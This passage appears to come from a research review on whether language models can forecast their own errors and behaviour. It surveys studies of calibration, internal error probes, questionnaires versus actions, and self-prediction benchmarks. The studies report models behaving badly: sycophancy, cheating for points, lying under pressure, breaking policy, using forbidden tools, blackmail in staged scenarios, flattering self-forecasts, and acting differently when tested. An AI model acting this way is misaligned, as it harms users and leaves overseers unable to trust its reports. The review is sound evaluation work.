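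This forecast scores 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 0.48, which is nearly half the maximum even though the forecast was wrong by 72 percentage points. Always answering 50% would score at least 0.75 on this type of question.

Opus also overestimated the effect of an explicit instruction. One prompt contained a problem about a jigsaw puzzle, a request for the answer in hours, and an instruction to give a smaller number than the one calculated. Opus predicted that removing the instruction to give a smaller number would change its answer most. However, it had not followed that instruction in any of its five original replies, and removing it had no effect. Removing the request for hours changed every reply, usually from 1 hour to 60 minutes.

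Sometimes a model recognises a habit but doesn't adjust its prediction enough to account for it. On a question from the stereotype dataset, Opus replied "not enough information" all five times, although the dataset's answer key named one of the people in the passage. Zeng and colleagues then showed Opus the correct answer and asked how likely it was to give that answer. Opus acknowledged that it might lean towards "not enough information", but still put the chance at 60%. Zeng and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

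### Choices that reveal uncertainty

A model may have information about its likely errors that it doesn't put into a forecast. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, looked for such information in models' choices. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The pair's aim is to get as many right answers as possible, so the model should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong.

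Ackerman compared these decisions with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. A model might pass on questions that look hard to anyone, so he controlled for features such as topic, length and, for science questions, human ratings of difficulty. The remaining correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, and few models showed a clear relationship on all four sets.

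Ackerman found that the decision to pass correlated more strongly with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, than with correctness. For the best model, the correlation with entropy was nearly 0.5. The model can't read these probabilities directly, but its choices seem to depend on something related to them. The surface features Ackerman controlled for may not include every visible sign of difficulty, so some of the correlation could still come from the question itself.

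The models used this information only partly. Some rarely passed a question to the teammate even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models in particular tended to answer too many questions themselves. The models may also have been uncertain about different questions during the game than in the earlier test. On questions they kept, they gave a different answer from the earlier test nearly 30% of the time.

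Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it answered in an earlier conversation, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. Because it can't see the earlier answer, it has to work out what it would have said. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than when told only that their reply had been lost, though the effect was modest. None of the other explanations Ackerman tested could account for the effect in OpenAI's GPT models.

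Asking a different question can also reveal information that a confidence rating misses. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and rate themselves in seven ways, including confidence, ability and the effort required. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure best. Using each model's best rating instead of its confidence raised the AUC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Part of that gain could be luck, because the researchers chose the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Most of the ratings also came after the answer, so the study shows that confidence ratings omit information, but not that models have that information before they answer.

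### Signals inside the model

In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a small network that estimates the chance that another model's answer is correct. Gnosis uses the model's internal calculations while it writes the answer, not its statements or choices. These calculations include the numbers in the model's final layer and a record of how much each token draws on the others. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on tens of thousands of the model's answers, labelled right or wrong, and left the model unchanged.

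Gnosis predicted errors on competition mathematics with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97 for four small models in Alibaba's Qwen family and 0.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It did nearly as well with only the first 40% of an answer. It can therefore flag a likely error partway through an answer, but it doesn't provide the forecast before answering that Kadavath and colleagues wanted.

Some of this information is also in the text of the answers. A separate model that read only this text had an AUC of 0.90 for the smallest Qwen model, against 0.95 for Gnosis. For gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.92 from the text alone, against 0.85 for Gnosis. The competitions also differ in difficulty, so Gnosis could score well partly by recognising hard problems.

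Ghasemabadi and Niu compare Gnosis with outside judges and simpler internal measures, but not with the models' own forecasts of their success. Gnosis therefore shows that the information exists, but not how much of it those forecasts would leave out. Gnosis was also trained to interpret the signals using thousands of marked answers, while a model asked for a forecast may have had no such training.

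Hathidara compares a small agent's stated confidence with an internal signal, the entropy of the tokens it writes. Before any training on forecasts, the agent's stated confidence predicted success with an AUC of 0.46 to 0.58 across the three environments, close to guessing. Token entropy predicted success better in all three, and most of that advantage remained after Hathidara controlled for step number and output length. The agent's token probabilities therefore contained information about its chances of success that its stated confidence did not convey. The agent had only 7 billion parameters, and the stated confidence of larger models may reflect more of this information.

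## Stated intentions and later actions

A model can refuse a request or get a question wrong in a single reply, but an action such as issuing a refund that company policy forbids usually takes several steps, and small errors in predicting each step add up. Suppose a task has 20 points at which an agent could break a rule, with an independent 1% chance at each. The agent will break the rule in 18% of runs. If the chance is 3%, it will do so in 46%. A model that predicts 1% at each point when the true chance is 3% will therefore underestimate its chance of breaking the rule during the task by more than 25 percentage points.

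The model must also predict how users and software will respond, and its priorities can change when other parties are involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated priorities with their choices in three social dilemmas, games in which the best choice for one player can be bad for the group. In the control condition, the models favoured their own payoff more than their earlier answers implied.

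Even on ordinary tasks, agents describe their own habits poorly. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, along with web search, a tool for running code and a simulated user who answered questions. Another model labelled 23 habits in the records, such as when the agent asked the user for details and what it did when the user's requirements conflicted. Song and colleagues then asked 14 of the models to choose the description that best fitted their typical behaviour.

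The models chose their own most common behaviour for 51% of the habits, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 70%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 35%. The models did have stable habits to report, since a model's profile on half the tasks most closely resembled its own profile on the other half about 90% of the time. Random guessing is an easy benchmark, because many models share habits and guessing what most assistants do would probably score above 33%.

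### Specific intentions and broad traits

Song and colleagues asked about typical behaviour without naming a task, and psychologists have long known that such general questions predict people's actions poorly. The most widely used personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits, which include conscientiousness. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps only a little in predicting whether they will go running before work tomorrow. Asking whether they intend to go is more useful.

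According to the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. Questions based on the theory specify the action, its target, the context and the time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20. Intentions therefore explain about 22% of the variation in behaviour (the square of the correlation), and traits rarely more than 4%.

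Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the same holds for 11 models released in 2024 or 2025. For each of four tasks, they wrote two policies, such as relying on one's own judgement or deferring to others when unsure. A model rated its attitude to a policy, the pressure to follow it, and its ability and intention to follow it. It then did the task, which the researchers hadn't told it to expect. In other runs, the model filled in a Big Five personality questionnaire instead of giving these ratings.

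The table shows the average correlation within a model between its answers and its behaviour. Positive figures mean that behaviour matched the answers or, for traits, went in the direction personality research predicts.

| Task | Behaviour measured | Better of two traits, same conversation | Policy questions, same conversation | Policy questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | How many of 32 cards, some carrying penalties, the model turns over | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
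| Sycophancy | How often it changes its answer to a moral dilemma after someone disagrees | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | How it adjusts its confidence in a factual answer on review | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Implicit bias | How strongly it links social groups with stereotypes | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Leaving out implicit bias, answers to the policy questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in the same conversation, close to the human figure for intentions, while the traits predicted almost nothing. The policy figures are for stated intention, except in the honesty task, where they are for attitude because it predicted behaviour better.

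The comparison put the traits at a disadvantage because each correlation compares different runs of one model, whereas a human study compares different people. A model's trait scores hardly differed between runs in any repeatable way. When the researchers repeated a combination of settings, the two scores had a correlation of 0.10 or less for every trait. Differences that are almost all noise can't predict behaviour, so the results don't show whether a personality questionnaire could distinguish a cautious model from a reckless one. Across the 11 models, those that reported more neuroticism did take fewer risks in the card game, as the theory predicts. But a link between openness and implicit bias was the opposite of the predicted one, and 11 models are too few for a firm conclusion.

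Answers to the policy questions did vary in a repeatable way, partly because the policy changed. In every task except the card game, the results fall into two clusters, one for each policy, rather than along a smooth trend. The correlation in those tasks therefore mostly shows whether a model acts more in line with the policy it rated higher. The 54 runs behind each figure then provide closer to one observation per model than 54 separate ones.

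The clusters may also explain the negative correlation for implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the models with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and still show it, sometimes more strongly. A simpler possibility is that the models endorsed the unbiased policy, rated the opposite one lower, and then gave much the same stereotyped answers whichever policy the questions had mentioned. Their behaviour would then match the policy they had rated lower, making the correlation negative even if good intentions had no effect. The models' bias did change little with the policy. Either way, an auditor who relied on a stated intention to avoid bias would have been misled.

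### A questionnaire that changes the behaviour

The link for sycophancy disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, because answering the questionnaire had been changing the behaviour. With no questionnaire beforehand, the models changed their answer 55% of the time when someone disagreed. They almost never did so after questions about using independent judgement, and did so 43% of the time after questions about deferring when unsure. Even the personality questionnaire lowered the rate to 17%, though it doesn't mention any of the tasks.

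The models' stated intentions were much more consistent than their behaviour. When models answered the sycophancy questions twice, their answers had a correlation of 0.59, similar to what de Bresser found when people repeated their survival forecasts. The correlation between their behaviour with the questionnaire in view and their behaviour without it was −0.02.

An overseer who asked the questions and ran the test in one conversation would have concluded that these models resist pressure, and then deployed models that yield to it more than half the time. Although the questionnaire failed as a forecast, the same result suggests that it could be useful as a simple instruction, since asking a model about independent judgement just before a task might make it less sycophantic.

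For honesty, most of the average correlation remained when the researchers separated the conversations, but models differed widely. Three had correlations above 0.85 and seven had 0.15 or less. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models characters to play, such as a youth pastor or a former Olympic discus thrower, to see whether a firmer identity would bring their behaviour closer to their self-descriptions. The characters made the models' questionnaire answers more repeatable, but none of the other nine models gained a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour. A company that gives its assistant a distinctive personality could therefore get distinctive self-descriptions without matching behaviour. None of the four tasks involved tools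 or a long interaction, so the results may not apply to agents.

### From preferences to advice and effort

A stated preference is a less direct guide to behaviour than a stated intention. A model that ranks one charity above another hasn't predicted any action, so its ranking is a forecast only if we assume the model will act on it. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested that assumption on five unnamed models from two companies. Each model chose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and separately ranked 36 of them. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

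In new conversations, the researchers asked which of two recipients a user should donate to. The models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98, and at 0.80 to 0.91 when a user asked how to divide $100,000. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences, but the request for advice acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

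The preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better when they liked the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. The model with the strongest link had a rank correlation of 0.64, which measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises. Its accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred.

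Slama and colleagues found no effect on tasks that required several steps and tools, but they could easily have missed a small one. They compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite on 53 general research tasks and 16 hacking challenges. With 1,325 runs per group on the research tasks, chance alone could shift the difference in success rates by about two percentage points, which is more than the effect in the reading test.

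Preferences seem to predict behaviour best when the later request closely resembles the original question. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question, but answering a reading question correctly is quite a different task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) similarly reports that, in seven models, preferences fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of its other choices but failed to work as incentives.

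### Allowing "it depends"

The answer options can matter as much as the subject of the question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two conflicting values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. They asked about every pair of 16 values and used the answers to rank the values for each model. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions serving different values, and ranked the values again from the models' choices. The correlation between the two rankings shows how far a model's choices follow its stated priorities.

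| Answers allowed about values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two only | One of the two only | Varied widely between models |
| Also "equal" or "it depends" | One of the two only | Markedly higher |
| Also "equal" or "it depends" | Also "equal" or "it depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers about values raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the stated ranking depended only on comparisons where the model had a definite view. Between 48% and 100% of the answers about values were neutral, depending on the model. When forced to choose, the model had stated apparent priorities where it was indifferent, and then did not follow them.

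When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, leaving too few choices for a reliable ranking. So the low correlations in that version don't show that the models acted against their values. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) had the same problem and had to drop Claude, one of its three models, because it stayed neutral. The figures for single models are also rough, because two unrelated rankings of 16 values would have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about one time in 20.

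The middle version is probably the most realistic for forecasting, because an agent partway through a task usually has to do something, even if it had no firm view beforehand. However, some agents can act on "it depends" by stopping to ask the user what to do, and the dilemmas leave out that option. A model that chooses between two actions in a story also hasn't carried out either of them.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking into its instructions and told it to follow the order strictly. This helped a few models, but many became less consistent with their ranking, including the Claude models. That is surprising, given how easily a few questions about independent judgement changed behaviour in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. One difference is that "use your own judgement" describes what to do when someone disagrees. To follow a ranking of 16 values, the model has to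 work out which values each action serves, and its answers may differ from the labels the researchers used for scoring.

### Why a stated intention can fail

Suppose an agent says it would never delete a file without asking, and then deletes one halfway through a long task. It may not know how it behaves in such situations. The question may not have matched the situation, for example if the agent took "a file" to mean one of the user's documents but deleted a temporary file that was blocking a program. Or the agent may have misreported, giving a reassuring answer despite having information that pointed to a different one. The failed forecast looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to run experiments to tell them apart.

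| Possible reason | What researchers could change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | Ask about habits where no answer looks better than another | Forecasts are just as inaccurate |
| The question doesn't match the situation | Add the details of the situation to the question | Forecasts become more accurate |
| The model misreports | Change what the model stands to gain or lose by its answer | The answer changes but the behaviour doesn't |

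A poorly matched question is the easiest problem to detect, because researchers can rewrite it. But they can add only so much detail. If they show the model everything up to the moment of deletion and ask what it would do next, it can carry on with the task instead of making a forecast. As the question gets closer to the real situation, it becomes more like another test of behaviour, and asking for a forecast saves less effort.

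Misreporting is harder to establish, because researchers have to show both that the model had the right information and that its answer was wrong. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' errors tended to make them look good, but this is only weak evidence of misreporting. A model that has learned from its training text how a good assistant behaves may describe that assistant without hiding anything. The evidence would be stronger if the model's other behaviour reflected the right information, as when Ackerman's models handed over questions they were likely to get wrong.

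The reasons models give for refusing are similarly ambiguous. When a model in Slama and colleagues' study declined to answer a reading question, it was more likely to object to cheating if the money would go to a recipient it liked less. Cheating was equally relevant whoever the recipient was, so the preference probably played a part. The model could have been concealing that preference, or it could have lacked access to the cause of its refusal and given a plausible one.

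Ignorance is the most likely explanation when forecasts stay wrong however researchers phrase the question and whatever incentives the model is given. The habits Song and colleagues studied would be useful for testing this, because several have no obviously flattering answer, such as whether an agent runs code before or after its first draft. Researchers would also have to check that they are measuring the behaviour the model forecast. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, an honest forecast about ordinary use will look wrong.

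All three reasons could explain the sycophancy results. The models endorsed independent judgement, yet without the questionnaire in view they gave way to 55% of objections. They may be unable to predict how easily they give way, they may have interpreted the question as being about a different kind of disagreement, or they may have given the answer expected of a good assistant. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by showing a model one of the dilemmas with the objection and asking how often it would change its answer. If its forecast rose to around 55%, the original question was probably too general. If the forecast stayed near zero, researchers could vary the penalty for admitting that it gives way.

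## Do self-predictions add to what outsiders already know?

A self-prediction is worth collecting only if it improves on what an overseer could predict without it. To test this, researchers fit a formula that predicts the outcome from covariates an outsider would have, such as the type of request. They then fit a second formula that also uses the self-prediction, and compare the two on cases that were not used to fit either. Any improvement in the second formula's predictions is the self-prediction's incremental information.

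Hurd and McGarry followed the same steps in their survival regressions, except that in the last one they tested both formulas on the people they had used to fit them. That is risky with a small sample, because adding a variable nearly always makes a formula fit the original data better, even if the variable is random.

### Adding the forecast to the type of request

In the earlier example, a model gave each of 100 requests either a 90% or a 10% chance of refusal, and its forecasts had a skill of 0.34. Suppose 25 of the requests were harmful, 75 were benign, and an outsider could tell which were which.

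| Type of request | Model's forecast | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% | 14 | 18 |
| Harmful | 10% | 4 | 7 |
| Benign | 90% | 0 | 2 |
| Benign | 10% | 2 | 73 |

The model refused 18 of the 25 harmful requests (72%) and 2 of the 75 benign ones (2.7%). An outsider who gave every request the refusal rate for its type would have a Brier score of

(25 × 0.72 × 0.28 + 75 × 0.027 × 0.973) ÷ 100 = 0.070.

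The model's own forecasts scored 0.106, or 0.098 after correction. If the outsider also used the model's forecasts, they would have four refusal rates instead of two: 78% and 57% for harmful requests, and 0% and 2.7% for benign ones. The Brier score would then fall to 0.068. The forecasts therefore remove only about 3% of the error that remains once the type of request is known, compared with a third of the error that remains when only the base rate is known. Most of what the model predicted correctly was its tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the outsider already knew about.

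Even the 3% gain may be due to chance. The forecasts lowered the Brier score on these 100 requests by 0.0022, but forecasts shuffled at random among requests of the same type would lower it by about 0.0024 on average. So there is no evidence here that the forecasts would help with new requests. The same percentages from thousands of requests would be good evidence of a small but real gain.

### The gain depends on the covariates

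Bhattacharyya and colleagues did this kind of analysis on models' errors, using the pseudo-*R*² to measure how well a formula fits. They started with a formula that used the lengths of the prompt and the response to predict whether an answer was correct. Adding the model's stated confidence raised the pseudo-*R*² by an average of 0.058 on standard tasks and 0.067 on harder ones.

They then replaced the lengths with a better covariate, a rating of how hard each task would be for a typical language model. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models under test, read the tasks and rated them. With these ratings included, stated confidence added only about 0.010 on standard tasks and 0.011 on harder ones, a sixth as much as before. On the harder tasks, its contribution was statistically clear for only half the models.

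Effort ratings lost even more of their value, which fell from 0.088 to 0.008 on standard tasks. The 12 models also ranked the tasks by effort in nearly the same order, as we would expect if they were mostly rating how hard each task was for any model. The models gave these ratings after answering, and the researchers did not test the formulas on new cases, so a forecast made in advance could add even less.

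A claim that self-predictions "add information" therefore means little without a list of the covariates. The same confidence rating could help someone who knows only the prompt's length but add almost nothing for someone who can ask a capable model to read the prompt.

### Nine behaviours and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar ran a much broader test, covering the nine behaviours described in the table. The tests for sycophancy, exam accuracy and cheating all use the same set of exam questions.

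| Behaviour | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Demographic bias | How much more or less often an applicant gets a loan, job or parole than a 40-year-old white man with the same case |
| Forbidden tools | How often an agent uses a prohibited tool as the pressure on it grows |
| Exam accuracy | The share of correct answers in each subject |
| Sycophancy | How often a model gives up a correct answer when the user insists on another |
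| Cheating for points | How often a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points |
| Breaking airline policy | How often a customer-service agent makes a booking change that the airline forbids |
| Handing over | How often the same agent transfers the customer to a human |
| Lying under pressure | How often a model contradicts its own stated belief when its instructions push it to |
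| Blackmail and similar acts | How often a model blackmails someone, leaks documents or lets someone die in a staged story |

The pool has six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each larger model counts twice, once with extra reasoning and once without, for a total of twelve.

Blandfort and Pawar chose the settings for each method on a practice set of conditions and wrote down what they expected to find. They then scored every method once on a separate set. The blackmail scenarios had no practice set, so the pair used settings chosen for the other behaviours. Nine of the 13 written expectations held, one held partly and three failed.

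### Fifteen ways to forecast

The methods differ in what information the forecaster has and whom the question is about. The table gives each method's average correlation with measured behaviour. In an item-informed forecast, the model sees up to 20 actual test questions per condition and predicts its behaviour on each, and the researchers average its predictions.

| Information | Method | Average correlation |
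|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | How often would you do this? | +0.04 |
| | How often would capable AI agents do this? | +0.16 |
| | How often would you put one value before another? | +0.09 |
| | In which of two situations would you be more likely to do this? | +0.22 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | The model predicts its own behaviour | +0.19 |
| | An outside analyst predicts it from the same examples | +0.28 |
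| | An outside analyst reads the record as one text | +0.30 |
| The exact test items | How often would you do this? | +0.24 |
| | How often would capable AI agents do this? | +0.28 |
| | The average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| | On which of two items would you be more likely to do this? | +0.22 |
| New scenarios to run the model on | Scenarios written from the description | +0.14 |
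| | Scenarios written with the test items in view | +0.11 |
| Only other models | The average of their self-reports from the description | +0.10 |
| | The cross-model mean of their measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Models given only a description could hardly predict which conditions would make a behaviour more common. They did better when they saw the exact items, but the typical self-prediction still reached only 27% of its noise ceiling, compared with 69% for the cross-model mean.

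The descriptions are part of the difficulty. Running the model on new scenarios written from the same descriptions gave a correlation of only +0.14, even though this method observes the model's behaviour instead of asking the model about it. The correlation was much higher for blackmail and similar acts, at +0.56, but showing the scenario writer the original test items halved it. The resulting scenarios looked like the original email inboxes but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

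The models' forecasts had little to do with their behaviour, and random noise was not the main reason. When the researchers repeated their questions, the forecasts had a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95. People's survival forecasts were informative but varied more when repeated, although asking a model the same question again at temperature 0 is an easier test than surveying a person a week later.

### How much is specific to one model?

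A model can't add much to an outsider's forecast if it behaves like every other model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the variation between conditions is specific to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with the cross-model mean ÷ noise ceiling)².

If a model's behaviour has a correlation of 0.6 with the cross-model mean and the noise ceiling is 0.9, other models' behaviour accounts for (0.6/0.9)², or 44%, of the variation that isn't measurement noise. It doesn't account for the remaining 56%.

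The next table sets these shares beside the three most important methods. Both kinds of question use the exact items.

| Behaviour | Model-specific share | "You" | "Capable AI agents" | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Cheating for points | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Sycophancy | intermediate | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Lying under pressure | intermediate | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
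| Forbidden tools | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Handing over | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Breaking airline policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | not reported | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

Models find the same exam subjects hard, so an outsider can learn almost everything about one model's pattern of exam results from other models. If self-predictions add no information there, that means little. Other models' behaviour did not help predict breaches of airline policy, so self-predictions had plenty of room to add information, but their correlation was only +0.11.

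The share of 0.97 is uncertain because it comes from only seven conditions. On the practice conditions, the cross-model mean correlated with policy violations at +0.32 instead of −0.09, so more of this behaviour may be common to all models. The formula also counts anything the average misses as specific to one model, including habits that two or three models share. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the shares to rank the behaviours and treat each share as an upper limit on what a model could report about itself.

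Models differ in repeatable ways. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how concrete a word is. On average, 32.1% of the variation in ratings was common to the models, and 16.9% came from how individual models rated particular words. The second figure excludes random variation and any model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. It ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. Rating words is very different from breaking a company's rules, but the results make it less likely that self-predictions are generic only because all models are alike.

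Models' self-descriptions don't seem to reflect how the models differ from one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares nine models' self-descriptions with people's ratings of them. The two were unrelated or went in opposite directions for every trait except verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, yet people rated it the most guarded of the nine. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the ratings record people's impressions, not how often the models behaved in a given way.

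### Asking about AI agents in general

The generic-agent question is the simplest way to check whether a self-prediction is about the model giving it. The researchers show the model the same information but ask what capable AI agents in general would do. If models used knowledge of themselves, they should forecast better when asked what "you" would do.

Asking models about themselves did not predict their behaviour better than asking about a generic agent. With the exact items, the average correlation was +0.28 for the generic-agent question and +0.24 for the self-prediction. The 95% interval for the advantage of asking about "you" ran from −0.10 to +0.03. Models saw only the opening of the long agent tasks, but this can't explain the result, because the averages on the five behaviours without such tasks were +0.37 for the generic-agent question and +0.31 for the self-prediction.

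The wording could still have hidden a difference between predictions about "you" and predictions about AI agents in general. The descriptions addressed the model as "you", so when asked about AI agents it might have predicted its own response and given that as the answer. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and varied only whether the final question asked about "you" or AI agents. For the six smaller models, asking about "you" gave +0.07 from a description and +0.37 with the items, while asking about AI agents gave +0.06 and +0.38.

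When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the original questions, from "you" to AI agents, the share of answers that were exactly 0% fell from 72% to 49%. A model tended to state a policy when asked about itself, such as "I would not", whereas the same model estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents. In one case, it reasoned that a typical assistant "will heavily weight the user's confidence".

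These differences could have reflected how the model really behaves. For example, a model that rates itself as more likely than AI agents in general to give in on law questions might really give in on them more than other models do. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the gap between a model's two answers predicted how its behaviour differed from the average across models. In four versions of this test, the correlations were between −0.03 and +0.05, and none was clearly different from zero.

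The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24), but averaging favours the other models because it cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer test compares how well one model's answers correlate with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of each of the other models. Those correlations averaged +0.27 and +0.25, respectively. In the practice conditions, models' advantage in predicting themselves had seemed larger for forbidden tools and exam accuracy, but it disappeared or reversed in the final test.

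### The same record, read by someone else

In a test by Blandfort and Pawar, models were no better than an outside analyst at using their own past behaviour to predict what they would do. The researchers gave each model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the rest. They gave the same records to Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the models tested, and told it which model the records described. Its forecasts had a correlation of +0.28 with behaviour, compared with +0.19 for the models' own.

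Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better at this kind of task than some of the models it was compared with. To allow for that, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's. Telling a model that the record was its own made no difference either.

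*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for errors. Qwen2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly. A company with records of a model's behaviour may therefore get better predictions by giving them to the most capable analyst available than by giving them to the model itself.

### What remains after the cross-model mean

Forecasts from two sources can both be good because they contain the same information. A partial correlation measures what a self-prediction contributes once that overlap is gone:

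partial correlation = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) ÷ √[(1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)].

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between the self-prediction and behaviour, *r*₂ is the correlation between the self-prediction and the cross-model mean, and *r*₃ is the correlation between the cross-model mean and behaviour. If *r*₁ = 0.3, *r*₂ = 0.5 and *r*₃ = 0.6, the partial correlation is zero, because *r*₂ × *r*₃ = *r*₁. The self-prediction then adds nothing to the cross-model mean, even though it correlates moderately with behaviour.

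In Blandfort and Pawar's final test, self-predictions from a description had an average partial correlation of +0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.14. For item-informed self-predictions, the average was +0.12, with an interval from +0.05 to +0.20, and the correlation was positive for 52 of the 87 combinations of model and behaviour. At a partial correlation of 0.12, self-predictions account for a little over 1% of the variation that the cross-model mean leaves unexplained.

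Most of that contribution came from sycophancy (+0.21) and demographic bias (+0.15). Only the demographic bias result was among the written expectations. Even that gain may not come from self-knowledge. A careful reader could notice something in the test items that the cross-model mean misses, and this would be counted as part of the self-prediction's contribution.

An overseer combining two forecasts must decide how much weight to give each, so the partial correlations don't show that the overseer could use the extra information. Blandfort and Pawar learned the weights on some of the practice conditions and applied them to others, which comes closest to a test on unseen cases. The combined forecast had an average correlation of +0.56 across seven behaviours, about the same as the cross-model mean alone. Adding self-predictions helped slightly for demographic bias, raising the correlation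 from +0.49 to +0.53, but it made forecasts of both airline behaviours worse.

An average over all cases can hide information about the cases where models differ. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal numbers or a different model's. Over all questions, the model's own numbers had no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so signs that one would fail usually applied to the other too.

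When Ashuach and colleagues considered only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own numbers did about 5% better on factual questions but had no advantage in mathematics. Choosing these questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, since any sign that the other model will succeed is now a sign that this one will fail. That can't fully explain the factual result, because the same disadvantage applied in mathematics. The result suggests that comparing a model with others can miss a little information specific to that model, though the model may be unable to report it, as with Ashok and May's probe.

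*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model's words can help. It tests how well a predictor anticipates a model's behaviour after reading an explanation of one of the model's answers. Explanations by the model itself helped more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The model's explanations came after its answer, so they are not forecasts, and they may have helped by revealing how it had approached that question. But they show that not everything a model writes about itself is generic.

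### A bias in the model's favour

Asking about "you" made forecasts more flattering but not more accurate. For the six of the nine behaviours that are clearly harmful, the model's forecast from a description was on average 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it was not one of their advance predictions.

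For exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, the shift was in the opposite direction. When they had only a description, models predicted accuracy 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them.

The table shows how far the forecasts from descriptions were above or below the measured rates, on average, in percentage points.

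| Behaviour | "You" | "Capable AI agents" |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Cheating for points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| Forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 |

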